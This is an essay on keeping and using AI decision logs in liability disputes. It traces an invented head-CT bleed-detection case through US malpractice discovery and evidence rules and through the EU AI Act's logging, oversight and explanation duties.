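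The HIPAA row is uncertain because the rule doesn't mention audit logs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* (2003) requires six years' retention for written policies and for records of any "action, activity or assessment" that the security rules require an organisation to document. The compliance firm Schellman explains how this could include audit logs. The health department's newsletter describes audit trails as records of system "activity", the same word the regulation uses. LDM Law's *How Long Must Audit Logs Be Retained* (2023) treats the question as unsettled. A hospital that keeps its logs for six years avoids the question but stores more personal data.

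California's four-year minimum applies to employers that use automated systems in hiring or promotion, under rules that took effect on 1 October 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025). An employer that uses the same screening tool in California and the EU could therefore face a four-year minimum in California and a six-month minimum in the EU for much the same data.

### Deleted in month seven, sued in month 24

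The most serious mismatch is between the six-month retention period for logs and the three-year period for bringing a product liability claim. Suppose a provider starts selling the head-CT tool in the EU in October 2028, when both sets of rules apply to new medical products. A patient is scanned in January 2029, and seven months later, in August, the provider deletes that night's log on its usual schedule. In January 2031, two years after the scan, the patient sues the provider, claiming that a defect in the tool kept the warning off the radiologist's screen.

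The claim is in time, since the three years can't have run out before January 2032. The deletion was lawful only if six months was long enough for the system's purpose, which the AI Act leaves open. The patient could argue that a tool for emergency diagnosis needs logs that last as long as the right to sue. This example assumes, though, that the provider was entitled to delete the logs.

Under the European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a patient who presents a plausible case can have the court order the provider to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the provider fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The natural reading is that this presumption does not apply to a log deleted 17 months before the lawsuit, because the provider no longer has it to disclose. No court has tested this reading, because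 the directive covers only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

The court must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, if the patient shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it. The directive mentions technical or scientific complexity "in particular", so the patient could argue that a missing log also counts as an excessive difficulty. But the patient still has to show that a defect is likely, and the deleted log may have been the best evidence of one.

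The deletion can hurt the provider just as badly. Although the provider may rebut either presumption, its best defence, if the tool worked, would have been the deleted entry showing that the flag left the server at 02:16:30. The radiologist, whom the patient would sue under national malpractice law, may have needed the same entry to show that the warning came too late.

The hospital could have prevented all this when it learned of the missed bleed from the second CT, two days after the first scan. It could have copied the entry, asked the vendor for the 640-byte proof and told the vendor to suspend deletion. If an outside service had timestamped the root, the hospital could then show in month 24 that its copy matched the log, even though the log no longer existed. Preserving evidence at this stage is also prudent because courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence after it should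 have expected a lawsuit.

Many errors take longer than two days to surface. A patient with a missed tumour may not find out for years, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. Someone therefore has to choose a longer retention period in advance. Three years is too short, because the time limit for suing starts only when the injured person knows or should know enough to sue. Ten years from the decision would cover the ordinary limit for product claims, because that limit runs from the day the tool went on the market, and a decision made with the tool never comes before that day.

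### When the vendor runs the model

If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor holds the four rows of the invented entry that come from the AI server, and the hospital holds the rest. If the vendor rents its model from another company, that company may hold some of the vendor's four rows.

The AI Act requires each party to keep only the logs under its own control. It doesn't specify whether that includes a log the hospital can view through the vendor's website but can't download. The article that lets regulators demand access to the logs a provider controls gives no such right to hospitals or patients. The Act also requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, but the hospital is not a party to that agreement. The AI Office, the EU body that helps enforce the Act, may publish voluntary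 model terms, but only for contracts between providers and their suppliers.

The hospital therefore has to secure access in its own contract. The terms that would have mattered in the head-CT case are these:

- The vendor sends the hospital a copy of each entry when it issues the result, including the version, threshold and score. A right to request entries later is worth less, because the vendor may have deleted them before anyone knows to ask.
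- The vendor keeps its own copy for an agreed period and suspends deletion when the hospital gives notice of a possible dispute.
- The vendor regularly supplies the signed root, and gives the hospital the key for checking it when the contract begins.
- The vendor keeps retired versions of the model in working order, so that an expert can replay an old scan.
- The hospital may show the material to a court, a regulator or the patient's expert despite any confidentiality clause.
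- The same duties bind the vendor's suppliers, and they continue after the contract ends or the vendor is sold or goes bankrupt. The AI Act tells member states to arrange for technical documentation to remain available if a provider goes bankrupt, but its article on logs contains no such instruction.

A small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms. The first is the most important to insist on, because a clinic that already has the entry depends much less on the vendor's cooperation.

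A signed contract doesn't prove that anyone is keeping the logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists proof of log retention among the evidence that smaller deployers tend to lack. The simplest test is to request the log entry for a scan from five months ago and check what comes back.

### The case against keeping everything

Storage cost is a poor reason to delete decision records, and concerns about privacy and lawsuits are stronger ones. A hospital that runs 100,000 scans through AI tools each year would add half a gigabyte of records annually, assuming that each entry takes 5 kilobytes and points to the archived images instead of copying them.

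Decision records contain health data and details of how named employees work, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Under the storage limitation principle in EU data protection law, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. A hospital that keeps records in case it is sued has a stronger justification if it can name the kind of claim it expects and the deadline for bringing it, because the general possibility of a lawsuit could justify keeping almost anything forever.

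Some designs try to delete data without losing the proof that the log is intact. *aiAuthZ* encrypts each entry's content and erases it when the retention period ends, but keeps the hashes and the outcome. The chain still passes its check, and the system records the erasure as a new entry. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets an operator prove that it deleted only the old events that everyone had agreed to delete, so an auditor can tell scheduled deletion from a cover-up.

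Neither method removes the privacy problem. If the remaining line contains a patient number and the words "suspected bleed", it is still health data about an identifiable person. Replacing the words with a hash may not help, because hashes don't conceal a field with only a few possible values, as Beshane notes. Anyone could hash "bleed" and "no bleed" and see which matches. Engineers can prevent this by adding a secret random value before hashing.

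Lawyers who defend hospitals add that a large archive gives the other side more to search. James Flynn of the law firm Epstein Becker Green asks whether an AI output materially informed or documented the clinical decision. He accepts that prompts and confidence scores may be worth keeping for audits, but warns that keeping too much creates its own litigation risk. His colleague Alaap Shah would put content that a clinician has reviewed in the medical record, leave drafts and advice to the hospital's retention policy, and keep system logs and confidence scores in a separate technical file.

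A patient's lawyer could search years of viewing times for a pattern of hasty readings, although the same data could also show that nine seconds was normal for a careful radiologist. Moving scores and logs to a separate file makes the chart easier to read, but it doesn't by itself stop a court from obtaining them. It also creates a risk if the two files have different deletion dates. The score of 0.63 and the threshold of 0.50 might be deleted years before the chart entry showing that the radiologist dismissed the flag. The technical file therefore has to keep the few fields that explain the decision for as long as the chart keeps the decision. The rest of the technical log, such as server messages and routine performance data, can usually be deleted much sooner.

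Keeping only the cases in which the radiologist overrode the tool would shrink the archive further, but it would discard every bleed that both missed. It would also make it impossible to work out how often this radiologist dismissed a flag.

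## How malpractice courts obtain and use the record

A hospital that has kept the entry for the head CT doesn't have to volunteer it. The patient's lawyer will usually start with the chart, which contains a signed report of "no bleed" and may not mention the AI tool. To see the rest of the record, the lawyer has to request it in discovery, and the hospital can object. Judges have ruled on similar objections for more than a decade, mostly in disputes over the audit trails of electronic health records.

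### When a patient can get the audit trail

The audit trail of a health record lists who opened it, when and where, and what they changed. US hospitals have to keep one, but a patient who sues has no automatic right to see it.

In *Vargas v Lee* (2019), a patient developed an infection after foot surgery and needed an amputation. A New York appeals court overruled the trial judge and let the patient's side obtain the audit trail, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Audit trail, i.e., metadata showing who accessed plaintiff's medical records*. The trail was likely to lead to information about postoperative care, and it would let the patient's lawyers check whether the chart was complete and unaltered. It helped that their request covered only the period just after surgery. The hospital argued that some of the data might be useless to them but did not deny that the trail contained information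 about the patient's care.

Other New York judges presume the opposite. In *Banker v Scherl* (2025), the New York County Supreme Court, a trial court, stated the general rule that an audit trail is not relevant to a malpractice case unless the patient shows, "beyond mere conjecture", that it holds relevant information which the chart and witnesses cannot supply. That wording comes from a 2019 decision, *Punter*, which an appeals court upheld in 2021. *A Pandora's Box* (Keris, 2017), a survey for lawyers who defend hospitals, cites a Brooklyn judge who thought it insufficient to say that the trail might reveal the "timing and substance" of the care. It also cites decisions that reject requests outright unless the patient alleges tampering, a cover-up or improper access.

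The plaintiffs in *Banker* met the stricter test by pointing to gaps in the chart, conflicting dates for examinations and treatment, and entries that they said someone had altered or added later. One report described a scan of Banker, a man, as a scan of a woman. In December 2025 the judge ordered the defendants to hand over the audit trail within a month, noting that it would help both sides work out whether the records contained errors. The opinion was not selected for official publication, so it is better evidence of how judges apply the test than of any change in it.

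A chart that contains only the signed report is therefore a problem for our patient, because nothing in it looks wrong and the lawyer may not know that a flag existed. The lawyer can ask the radiologist under oath, before trial, whether the hospital ran an AI tool on the scan. If the radiologist says yes and the chart doesn't contain the result, the lawyer can name exactly what is missing.

Judges have also ordered production when nobody alleged tampering and the dispute was over who had received certain information. Keris describes *Prantner v United States* (2012), which is close to the head-CT case. A doctor asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that nothing showed he had received a critical laboratory result. The audit trail showed that the result had been available to him while the patient was still in hospital, and when lawyers confronted him with it, he admitted he might have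 known. The judge let the case continue. The trail showed only that he had access to the result, whereas the CT entry shows that someone opened the marked image under the radiologist's account.

### From charts to AI outputs

Judges have already ordered a company to hand over AI logs in cases outside medicine. In the copyright suits that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI in New York, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to stop deleting ChatGPT's output logs, and in November 2025 to produce 20 million de-identified conversations. The publishers wanted these as evidence of patterns across many users. A malpractice plaintiff needs only one entry, so a hospital would have difficulty arguing that producing it is an undue burden.

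The rulings on charts are more relevant to malpractice, and their reasoning suggests that the score and threshold should be easier to obtain than ordinary metadata. Even under the stricter New York test, courts consider whether the information is available elsewhere. A radiologist can testify about when they opened a scan, but not about a score the software never displayed.

But the request has to cover all five systems that hold the entry's rows. In *Picco v Glenn* (2015), another case in Keris's survey, a hospital had promised a "complete audit trail" and then produced it in pieces. The federal court in Colorado ordered the hospital to include data from separate systems such as the radiology department's, to give the patient's expert at least 16 hours in the record system, and to pay for a database manager to help. The court also said the hospital could not hand over "building blocks" and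 leave the patient to assemble them. The hospital had made its promise in a settlement, so the ruling doesn't oblige every hospital to produce as much. If an outside vendor that is not a defendant holds some of the rows, the lawyer can subpoena the vendor.

Patients may have to pay to get the record in a more convenient form. A Virginia court told a hospital to estimate the cost of copying a record and its metadata onto USB drives, and told the patient to pay that cost if she wanted them in that form.

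A patient could find it harder to obtain a replay of the scan than the log entry. In *Borum v Smith* (2017), a federal magistrate judge in Kentucky let the plaintiff inspect a hospital's record system on site and receive the full audit trail, but refused to let her create a hypothetical test patient in it. Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case* explains the judge's reasoning that discovery is for learning existing facts, and a test patient would create new ones. A hospital could make the same objection to running the bleed detector again. The patient has a decent reply, because a replay uses the original scan and the original software release, and the federal discovery rules let a party "test" electronic information as well as copy it. Running the tool on a hundred other scans with calcifications would look much more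 like creating a test patient.

### Privilege

Hospitals review their own mistakes, and most US states protect these peer reviews from discovery so that doctors will speak frankly. In *Hall v Flannery* (2015), a federal case in Illinois, a hospital tried to extend that protection to the audit trail, which showed which parts of the chart the review committee had opened. *Is Metadata Privileged?*, in Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS, reports that a child had died after brain surgery and that the parent had received two charts that seemed to differ.

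The court ordered the hospital to produce the audit trail. The software had generated the trail in the ordinary course of business, not for the committee, and it recorded none of the committee's discussions. Keris reports that the court also rejected a claim of work-product protection, which covers material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. A Massachusetts court took a narrower view in *Moan v Massachusetts General Hospital* (2016), requiring the hospital to produce its audit trails but allowing it to withhold the names of those who had investigated for the committee.

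Keris objects that a list of what reviewers looked at can expose what worried them, and that doctors may avoid looking closely if the other side will find out. AI logs would make this worse. If the hospital's safety team responded to the second CT by replaying the first scan at several thresholds, a log of those runs would reveal the team's theory of what went wrong much more clearly than a list of opened pages would.

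Under the reasoning in *Hall*, the rows that the software wrote on the night of the scan are not privileged, even if a committee studies them later. The status of the outcome row is less clear, because in the invented entry it records the reviewers' opinion that the bleed is visible on the first scan, which may be a peer-review finding. The hospital would be wise to record only that the second CT showed a bleed and keep the reviewers' opinion in the committee's own file. Otherwise it risks a dispute over whether it has given up the privilege.

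### Getting the record before a jury

Material a patient obtains in discovery doesn't automatically reach the jury. State courts, which hear most malpractice suits, have their own rules of evidence, but many states model theirs on the federal rules, so the federal rules are a fair guide.

The party offering the entry has to authenticate it by showing that it is what the party says it is. The standard is low, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the entry authentic. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic system generated the record and produces accurate results, so the party usually doesn't have to call an engineer as a witness. Rule 902(14) allows similar certification for copies of electronic data, which matching hashes can verify.

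A certificate doesn't establish that the tool was right about the bleed. Furman (2026), chair of the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, stresses in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the other side can still argue that certified output is unreliable. The older Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the line between authenticity and accuracy by letting a party authenticate a record with proof that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines what would happen if the committee scrapped that rule. The committee's reporter has warned of unintended consequences for simpler machine records.

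A separate obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody could cross-examine the speaker when the statement was made. The business records exception, Rule 803(6), admits a record if someone with knowledge made it at or near the time of the event, the organisation kept it as part of its regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that it is untrustworthy.

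The radiologist's typed reason, "calcification", should qualify for the hearsay exception if the software asks for a reason at every override. A longer justification added after the second CT probably would not. The exception matters mainly to the radiologist, because the patient doesn't need it to use the radiologist's own words against them. In Furman's account, the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output such as the tool's score, because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine a program.

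What a party wants to prove with a row therefore matters as much as what the row contains.

| Part of the entry | What a party offers it to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the output and display | What the software did, and when | Authentication |
| "Calcification" | That the radiologist had a reason at the time | Hearsay, if the radiologist offers it |
| Flag and score | That the radiologist had a warning | Authentication |
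| Flag and score | That the scan showed a bleed | Reliability, normally through an expert |

Our patient needs the flag mainly to show that the radiologist was warned. Human experts can look at the scan and testify that the bleed is there, so the patient doesn't have to prove that the tool was reliable in general. But the radiologist may argue that the tool was too unreliable to heed, which would bring its error rates into the trial.

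### Rule 707

The proposed federal Rule 707 covers AI output that a party offers as expert opinion without calling an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example, an AI diagnostic report concluding that a physician had missed a diagnosis. A patient's lawyer could produce such a report by running the original scan through a newer tool. Rule 702 requires a human expert to have sufficient facts and to apply reliable methods reliably, and Rule 707 would set the same standard for the AI output.

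The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, and comments closed in February 2026. In May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided not to advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version would need more than three years to take effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* reports that the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

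The American Association for Justice feared that "machine-generated" evidence in the first draft would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit routinely. Other critics worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts. The Justice Department, which cast the only vote against publication, thought Rule 702 already covered the problem. Civil liberties and bar groups replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

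The revised draft covers only artificial intelligence, so it is narrower, but it is also stricter. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the output would also have to give advance notice.

The draft note to judges is the most interesting part for decision records. Under the note, judges should review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether tests validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case. Even without the rule, a lawyer can ask an expert the same questions under Rule 702.

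### If the entry is gone

The hospital's duty to preserve evidence arguably began on 16 March, when the second CT made a lawsuit foreseeable. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information lost after that duty begins, but only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and nobody can restore or replace it.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the damage. The judge could, for instance, let the patient tell the jury that the hospital had a display log and lost it. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, and even gross carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost log was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must presume so, or decide the whole case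 against the party.

Suppose the vendor deletes its log of the scan in September, on its ordinary schedule. If nobody had noticed the missed bleed by then, Rule 37(e) does not apply. If the hospital knew about the missed bleed but forgot to tell the vendor to suspend deletion, the patient might obtain a corrective measure, provided the hospital had enough control over the log to be responsible for it. If a risk manager read the lawyer's letter and then told the vendor to proceed with the deletion, a judge could infer intent. If the hospital kept a copy of the entry, that would probably end the dispute over the deletion, because the copy replaces what was lost.

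State courts can be stricter. New York's highest court held in *Pegasus Aviation v Varig Logistica* (2015) that negligently destroying evidence can also justify an instruction to draw an adverse inference, if the other side proves the evidence was relevant.

Under the rules on lost evidence, a hospital risks a sanction if it logs what an AI displayed and then loses the log, but not if it never kept one, even though the patient lacks the evidence either way. These rules therefore give hospitals no reason to record more, and possibly a small reason to record less.

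### Four readings of the same entry

With the entry complete and admitted, the patient's lawyer would build the case on the recorded times, especially the nine seconds the radiologist spent on the marked image. An expert could add that fresh blood and calcification usually differ in density, which viewing software can measure quickly, and ask why the radiologist apparently didn't check. The lawyer would still have to prove that treatment that night would have prevented the brain damage, and the entry doesn't establish that.

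The radiologist would use the same rows to show that they had not ignored the flag, since they opened the image, formed a view and recorded it before anyone knew the outcome. The score was not far above the threshold, and the error rates of release 4.2.1 might show that the software often wrongly flagged calcifications. The software's record of a first reading without AI would help too, because the mock jurors were much more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan twice.

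The hospital's liability depends partly on whether it employs the radiologist, because an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence. If the radiologist works for an outside practice, the hospital will cite the display row as proof that its systems delivered the warning in time. But once the radiologist blames false alarms, the patient will ask who chose the tool, who approved the threshold, and whether the hospital already knew that staff were dismissing the tool's flags. To answer, the hospital needs its separate records of approvals and waivers.

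This record is very favorable to the vendor because it shows that the tool flagged the bleed more than seven minutes before the radiologist signed. The vendor would willingly hand over the entry and ask to be dismissed from the case. It would be less willing to disclose error rates for calcifications, which it might call a trade secret. Judges can order that those rates be disclosed only to the parties' experts.

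If the display row were missing, the radiologist could say that no warning appeared, the hospital could say that the vendor never delivered one, and the vendor could say that it did. The patient might then have to sue all three to find out what happened.

### The American Medical Association's plan

The AMA wants legislators to settle some of these disputes in advance. On 29 October 2026, shortly before it called for a liability shield, it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. Bettelheim reports that the November policy, besides creating the shield, would require AI companies to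 carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Insurers that make a tool compulsory would be responsible for its harmful errors, as would hospitals.

The disclosure duty would help almost everyone in the head-CT case, since the radiologist could look up the tool's false alarms before trial, and ideally before the scan. The insurance requirement also makes sense, because a right to sue a small software company is worth little if the company can't pay.

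The shield is harder to defend. The court in *Sampson* dismissed the negligence claim against the developer, and a shield might have protected the physicians too. If a legislature passed the shield without making vendors liable, a family like the one in *Sampson* could have nobody to sue. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does, but the dismissal in *Sampson* is a reason not to rely on that.

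A liability shield also weakens physicians' incentive to catch the tool's mistakes, even though catching them is much of the reason for physician review. It protects physicians who follow a faulty tool more clearly than those who overrule a sound one, so it could add to the pressure to agree with every flag.

Hospitals and device makers have set out their priorities mainly in the debate over FDA regulation. Hospitals want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, arguing that hospitals can't easily find flaws in a black box. They would have the same difficulty judging a tool before making it compulsory, yet the AMA would hold them liable for the result. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Without some monitoring, though, vendors would have little current performance data to disclose.

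The plan's terms would also be hard to apply. Whether a physician used a product "as intended" depends on the release, its stated purpose and what appeared on the screen. It may be just as hard to decide whether a hospital required the tool. For example, a radiologist can't opt out of a worklist that the AI reorders, but can dismiss every flag on it.

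## What European Union law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events whether or not anyone sues, whereas US courts can order a hospital to hand over only records that already exist. The head-CT tool would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device that an independent body has to assess before the provider can sell it. Annex III of the Act also lists uses that make a system high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring.

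### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 is short. In the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. Its logs must cover events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
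- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

All three purposes concern how a system behaves over time, and none involves settling a dispute about one person. The Act's recital on record-keeping, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, also emphasizes compliance and monitoring. A provider could argue that a log of software errors, version changes and monthly alarm rates serves all three purposes, although it would contain nothing about our patient's scan. The patient's best reply is that Article 12 also requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", so a tool for diagnosing individual emergencies arguably needs logs that can trace individual results.

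The Act sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for a wanted person's face. These logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 does not require logs to identify a human reviewer for any other use. The list omits the model version, the score and the reviewer's conclusion. It also covers the input only when there was a match, so a search that missed the wanted person might leave no image to check.

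Some researchers read more into the general duty than its wording supports. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in a company's compliance, treats the system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags as mandatory fields. These fields are a sensible start for a decision record, but Article 12 doesn't list them for a head-CT tool or a hiring system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also goes beyond the text, reading Article 12 as requiring enough traceability to reconstruct how the system functioned. The paper acknowledges that the Act doesn't define any method of attesting which version of a model was running. Without such a method, an expert may be unable to replay the scan.

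*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) finds a stronger basis for detailed records in Article 14, on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on them, and disregard or reverse their output. A bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but fail to show that anyone could exercise this oversight. For example, "flag sent, 02:16:30" doesn't show that the radiologist had a chance to see the flag. The argument has limits, since Article 14 governs how providers design a system, and they could demonstrate a good design by testing the display. But those tests would not prove that the display worked on the night of the scan.

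Article 13 may help the parties to a lawsuit more directly. It requires the provider's instructions for use to state the accuracy the deployer can expect and any known circumstances that affect it. If the provider warned in them that the tool often mistakes calcifications for bleeds, the radiologist could cite a document written before anyone was harmed. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, so a hospital can ask about this before it buys the tool.

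### When the duties start

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a month before that date. Mahale quotes the reasons given in the regulation: "the delayed availability of standards" and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Access rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 |
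| New Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act logging, oversight and deployer duties for listed uses, such as credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but this exemption does not cover systems for public authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same reading for listed uses. A hospital could therefore still be using a head-CT tool in 2032 that never had to meet the logging duty. Whether the tool stays exempt depends on whether its software updates count as significant design changes. Moving from release 4.2.1 to 4.2.2 probably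 would not count, but replacing the neural network might.

For medical devices, even the 2028 date is uncertain. By August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it can limit the overlapping AI Act duties in those areas. It can limit the requirement that a tool produce logs, but not the deployer's duty to keep them. A hospital could therefore still have to keep whatever logs its tool produces, even if the tool no longer has to produce as many.

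Hogan Lovells describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 to move medical devices into Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where very few of the Act's provisions apply. The Omnibus has already moved machinery there. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a revised version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing bodies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. If the exemption becomes law, neither the tool's provider nor the hospital would have logging duties under the Act. Anyone designing a decision record for radiology therefore cannot count on the Act to make vendors cooperate.

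### What the draft standards add

The Act largely leaves it to technical standards to specify which events a system should log. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Most providers will probably follow the standard for logging, so its list of events may matter more in practice than Article 12.

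Two draft standards are relevant. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification, while prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. Smith reported on 5 June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at the enquiry stage, where national bodies comment on it.

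Catalogue entries are slightly more recent but less clear. A European standards site lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute, uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the international edition has been published or soon will be, but it marks the European version as a final draft. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a catalogue entry for the European standards bodies' draft, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027 and the status "Not Harmonized". Providers of credit and hiring systems would then have about six months to adapt before their duties began, and the Commission would still have to cite the standard. For now, following either draft gives providers no presumption of compliance.

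CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the public part of the international draft, in the version that went to a vote in November 2025. It suggests that a log entry can include the time, source, event type, severity, and content such as inputs and outputs. One example of an event type is a user override, which is close to the human response in the CT entry. But these components are optional, and the provider chooses which events to log according to risk. The provider has to link related entries only if doing so is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

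The draft also requires the provider to explain and justify in the technical documentation which events it chose to log. If the provider decided not to log what appeared on the radiologist's screen, a regulator in a later dispute could read the reasons the provider had recorded before anyone was harmed. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so a provider should also revisit its choice after the first disputed cases.

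The public part stops before the clause on required information. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, supplies some of the missing detail. It lists error codes, messages and severity; failed operations, retries, user notification and recovery; and timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. These records would help engineers diagnose faults. But the head-CT tool worked correctly on the night of the scan, so a log built around errors could contain very little about that night. The final draft may require more information.

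CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the public part of the European draft, contains little beyond its scope, definitions and table of contents. The headings follow the purposes in Article 12 almost one by one, with a separate part for remote biometric identification. One heading covers reassessing which events to log, but none covers reconstructing a single decision or recording an override. Requirements for these could still appear under the heading on helping deployers monitor a system. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it is unlikely to specify how a hospital's radiologists should record their reasons.

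### What regulators can obtain and deployers must do

A national authority can demand the documents that demonstrate a system's compliance and access to any logs the provider controls. For listed uses, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through that authority. If the documents don't show whether someone infringed those rights, such a body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. For example, if a rejected job applicant suspects that screening software penalises older candidates, an equality body could ask for tests that vary the candidate's age. These tests would be more informative than the employer's description of the software, but the applicant has no right to demand them.

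Anyone can complain to the authority about a breach of the Act, and the authority has to take complaints into account in its supervision. It does not have to decide the complainant's case or share the logs, and confidentiality rules restrict what it can disclose. The authority might therefore read the log of our patient's scan without the patient being able to see it.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor how the system operates, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. They must also keep the automatic logs that they control. The Article does not require the hospital to record the most contested parts of the decision: whether the radiologist saw the flag, what he or she decided, and the reason for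 rejecting the flag.

Deployers of systems listed in Annex III must also tell people when those systems make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty doesn't cover medical devices that Annex III doesn't list, so our patient may leave hospital without knowing that an AI tool analysed the scan, and would have no reason to ask for its result.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If an employer discovers that its screening tool has unlawfully rejected women, it must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. The provider must report the incident once it has established that the tool probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after either the provider or the employer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption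 of critical infrastructure.

The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps preserve the version an expert would need for a replay. But the rule applies only to investigations, so a routine update could already have replaced that version before anybody noticed the problem.

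For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches. Serious injuries are reported under device law. Whether the missed bleed counts as an incident involving the tool depends heavily on what the record shows. If the display log shows that the flag never appeared on screen, there may have been a malfunction that the provider has to report and fix.

### The right to an explanation

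A deployer owes an explanation under Article 86 only if the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person must also believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most listed uses, including credit and hiring, but not critical infrastructure.

The right does not cover most diagnostic devices, because they are high-risk as regulated products and not as uses listed in Annex III. Emergency patient triage is on that list and may be an exception. A tool that moves suspicious head scans to the top of the queue arguably performs triage. Even so, our patient would struggle to invoke the right, because the hospital sent the patient home despite the tool's output and not on the basis of it. The patient's argument would be stronger if the tool had missed the bleed and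 the radiologist had relied on that result.

Until December 2027, there is arguably no high-risk system for the Article 86 right to cover. On a plain reading of the dates, Mahale is correct that the article has applied since 2 August 2026, ahead of the logging duty. The Act applies from that date unless Article 113 makes an exception, and the exception for high-risk duties covers parts of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the postponed part of Chapter III includes Article 6(2), the rule that makes listed systems high-risk. It also includes the exemption for listed systems that don't materially influence decisions.

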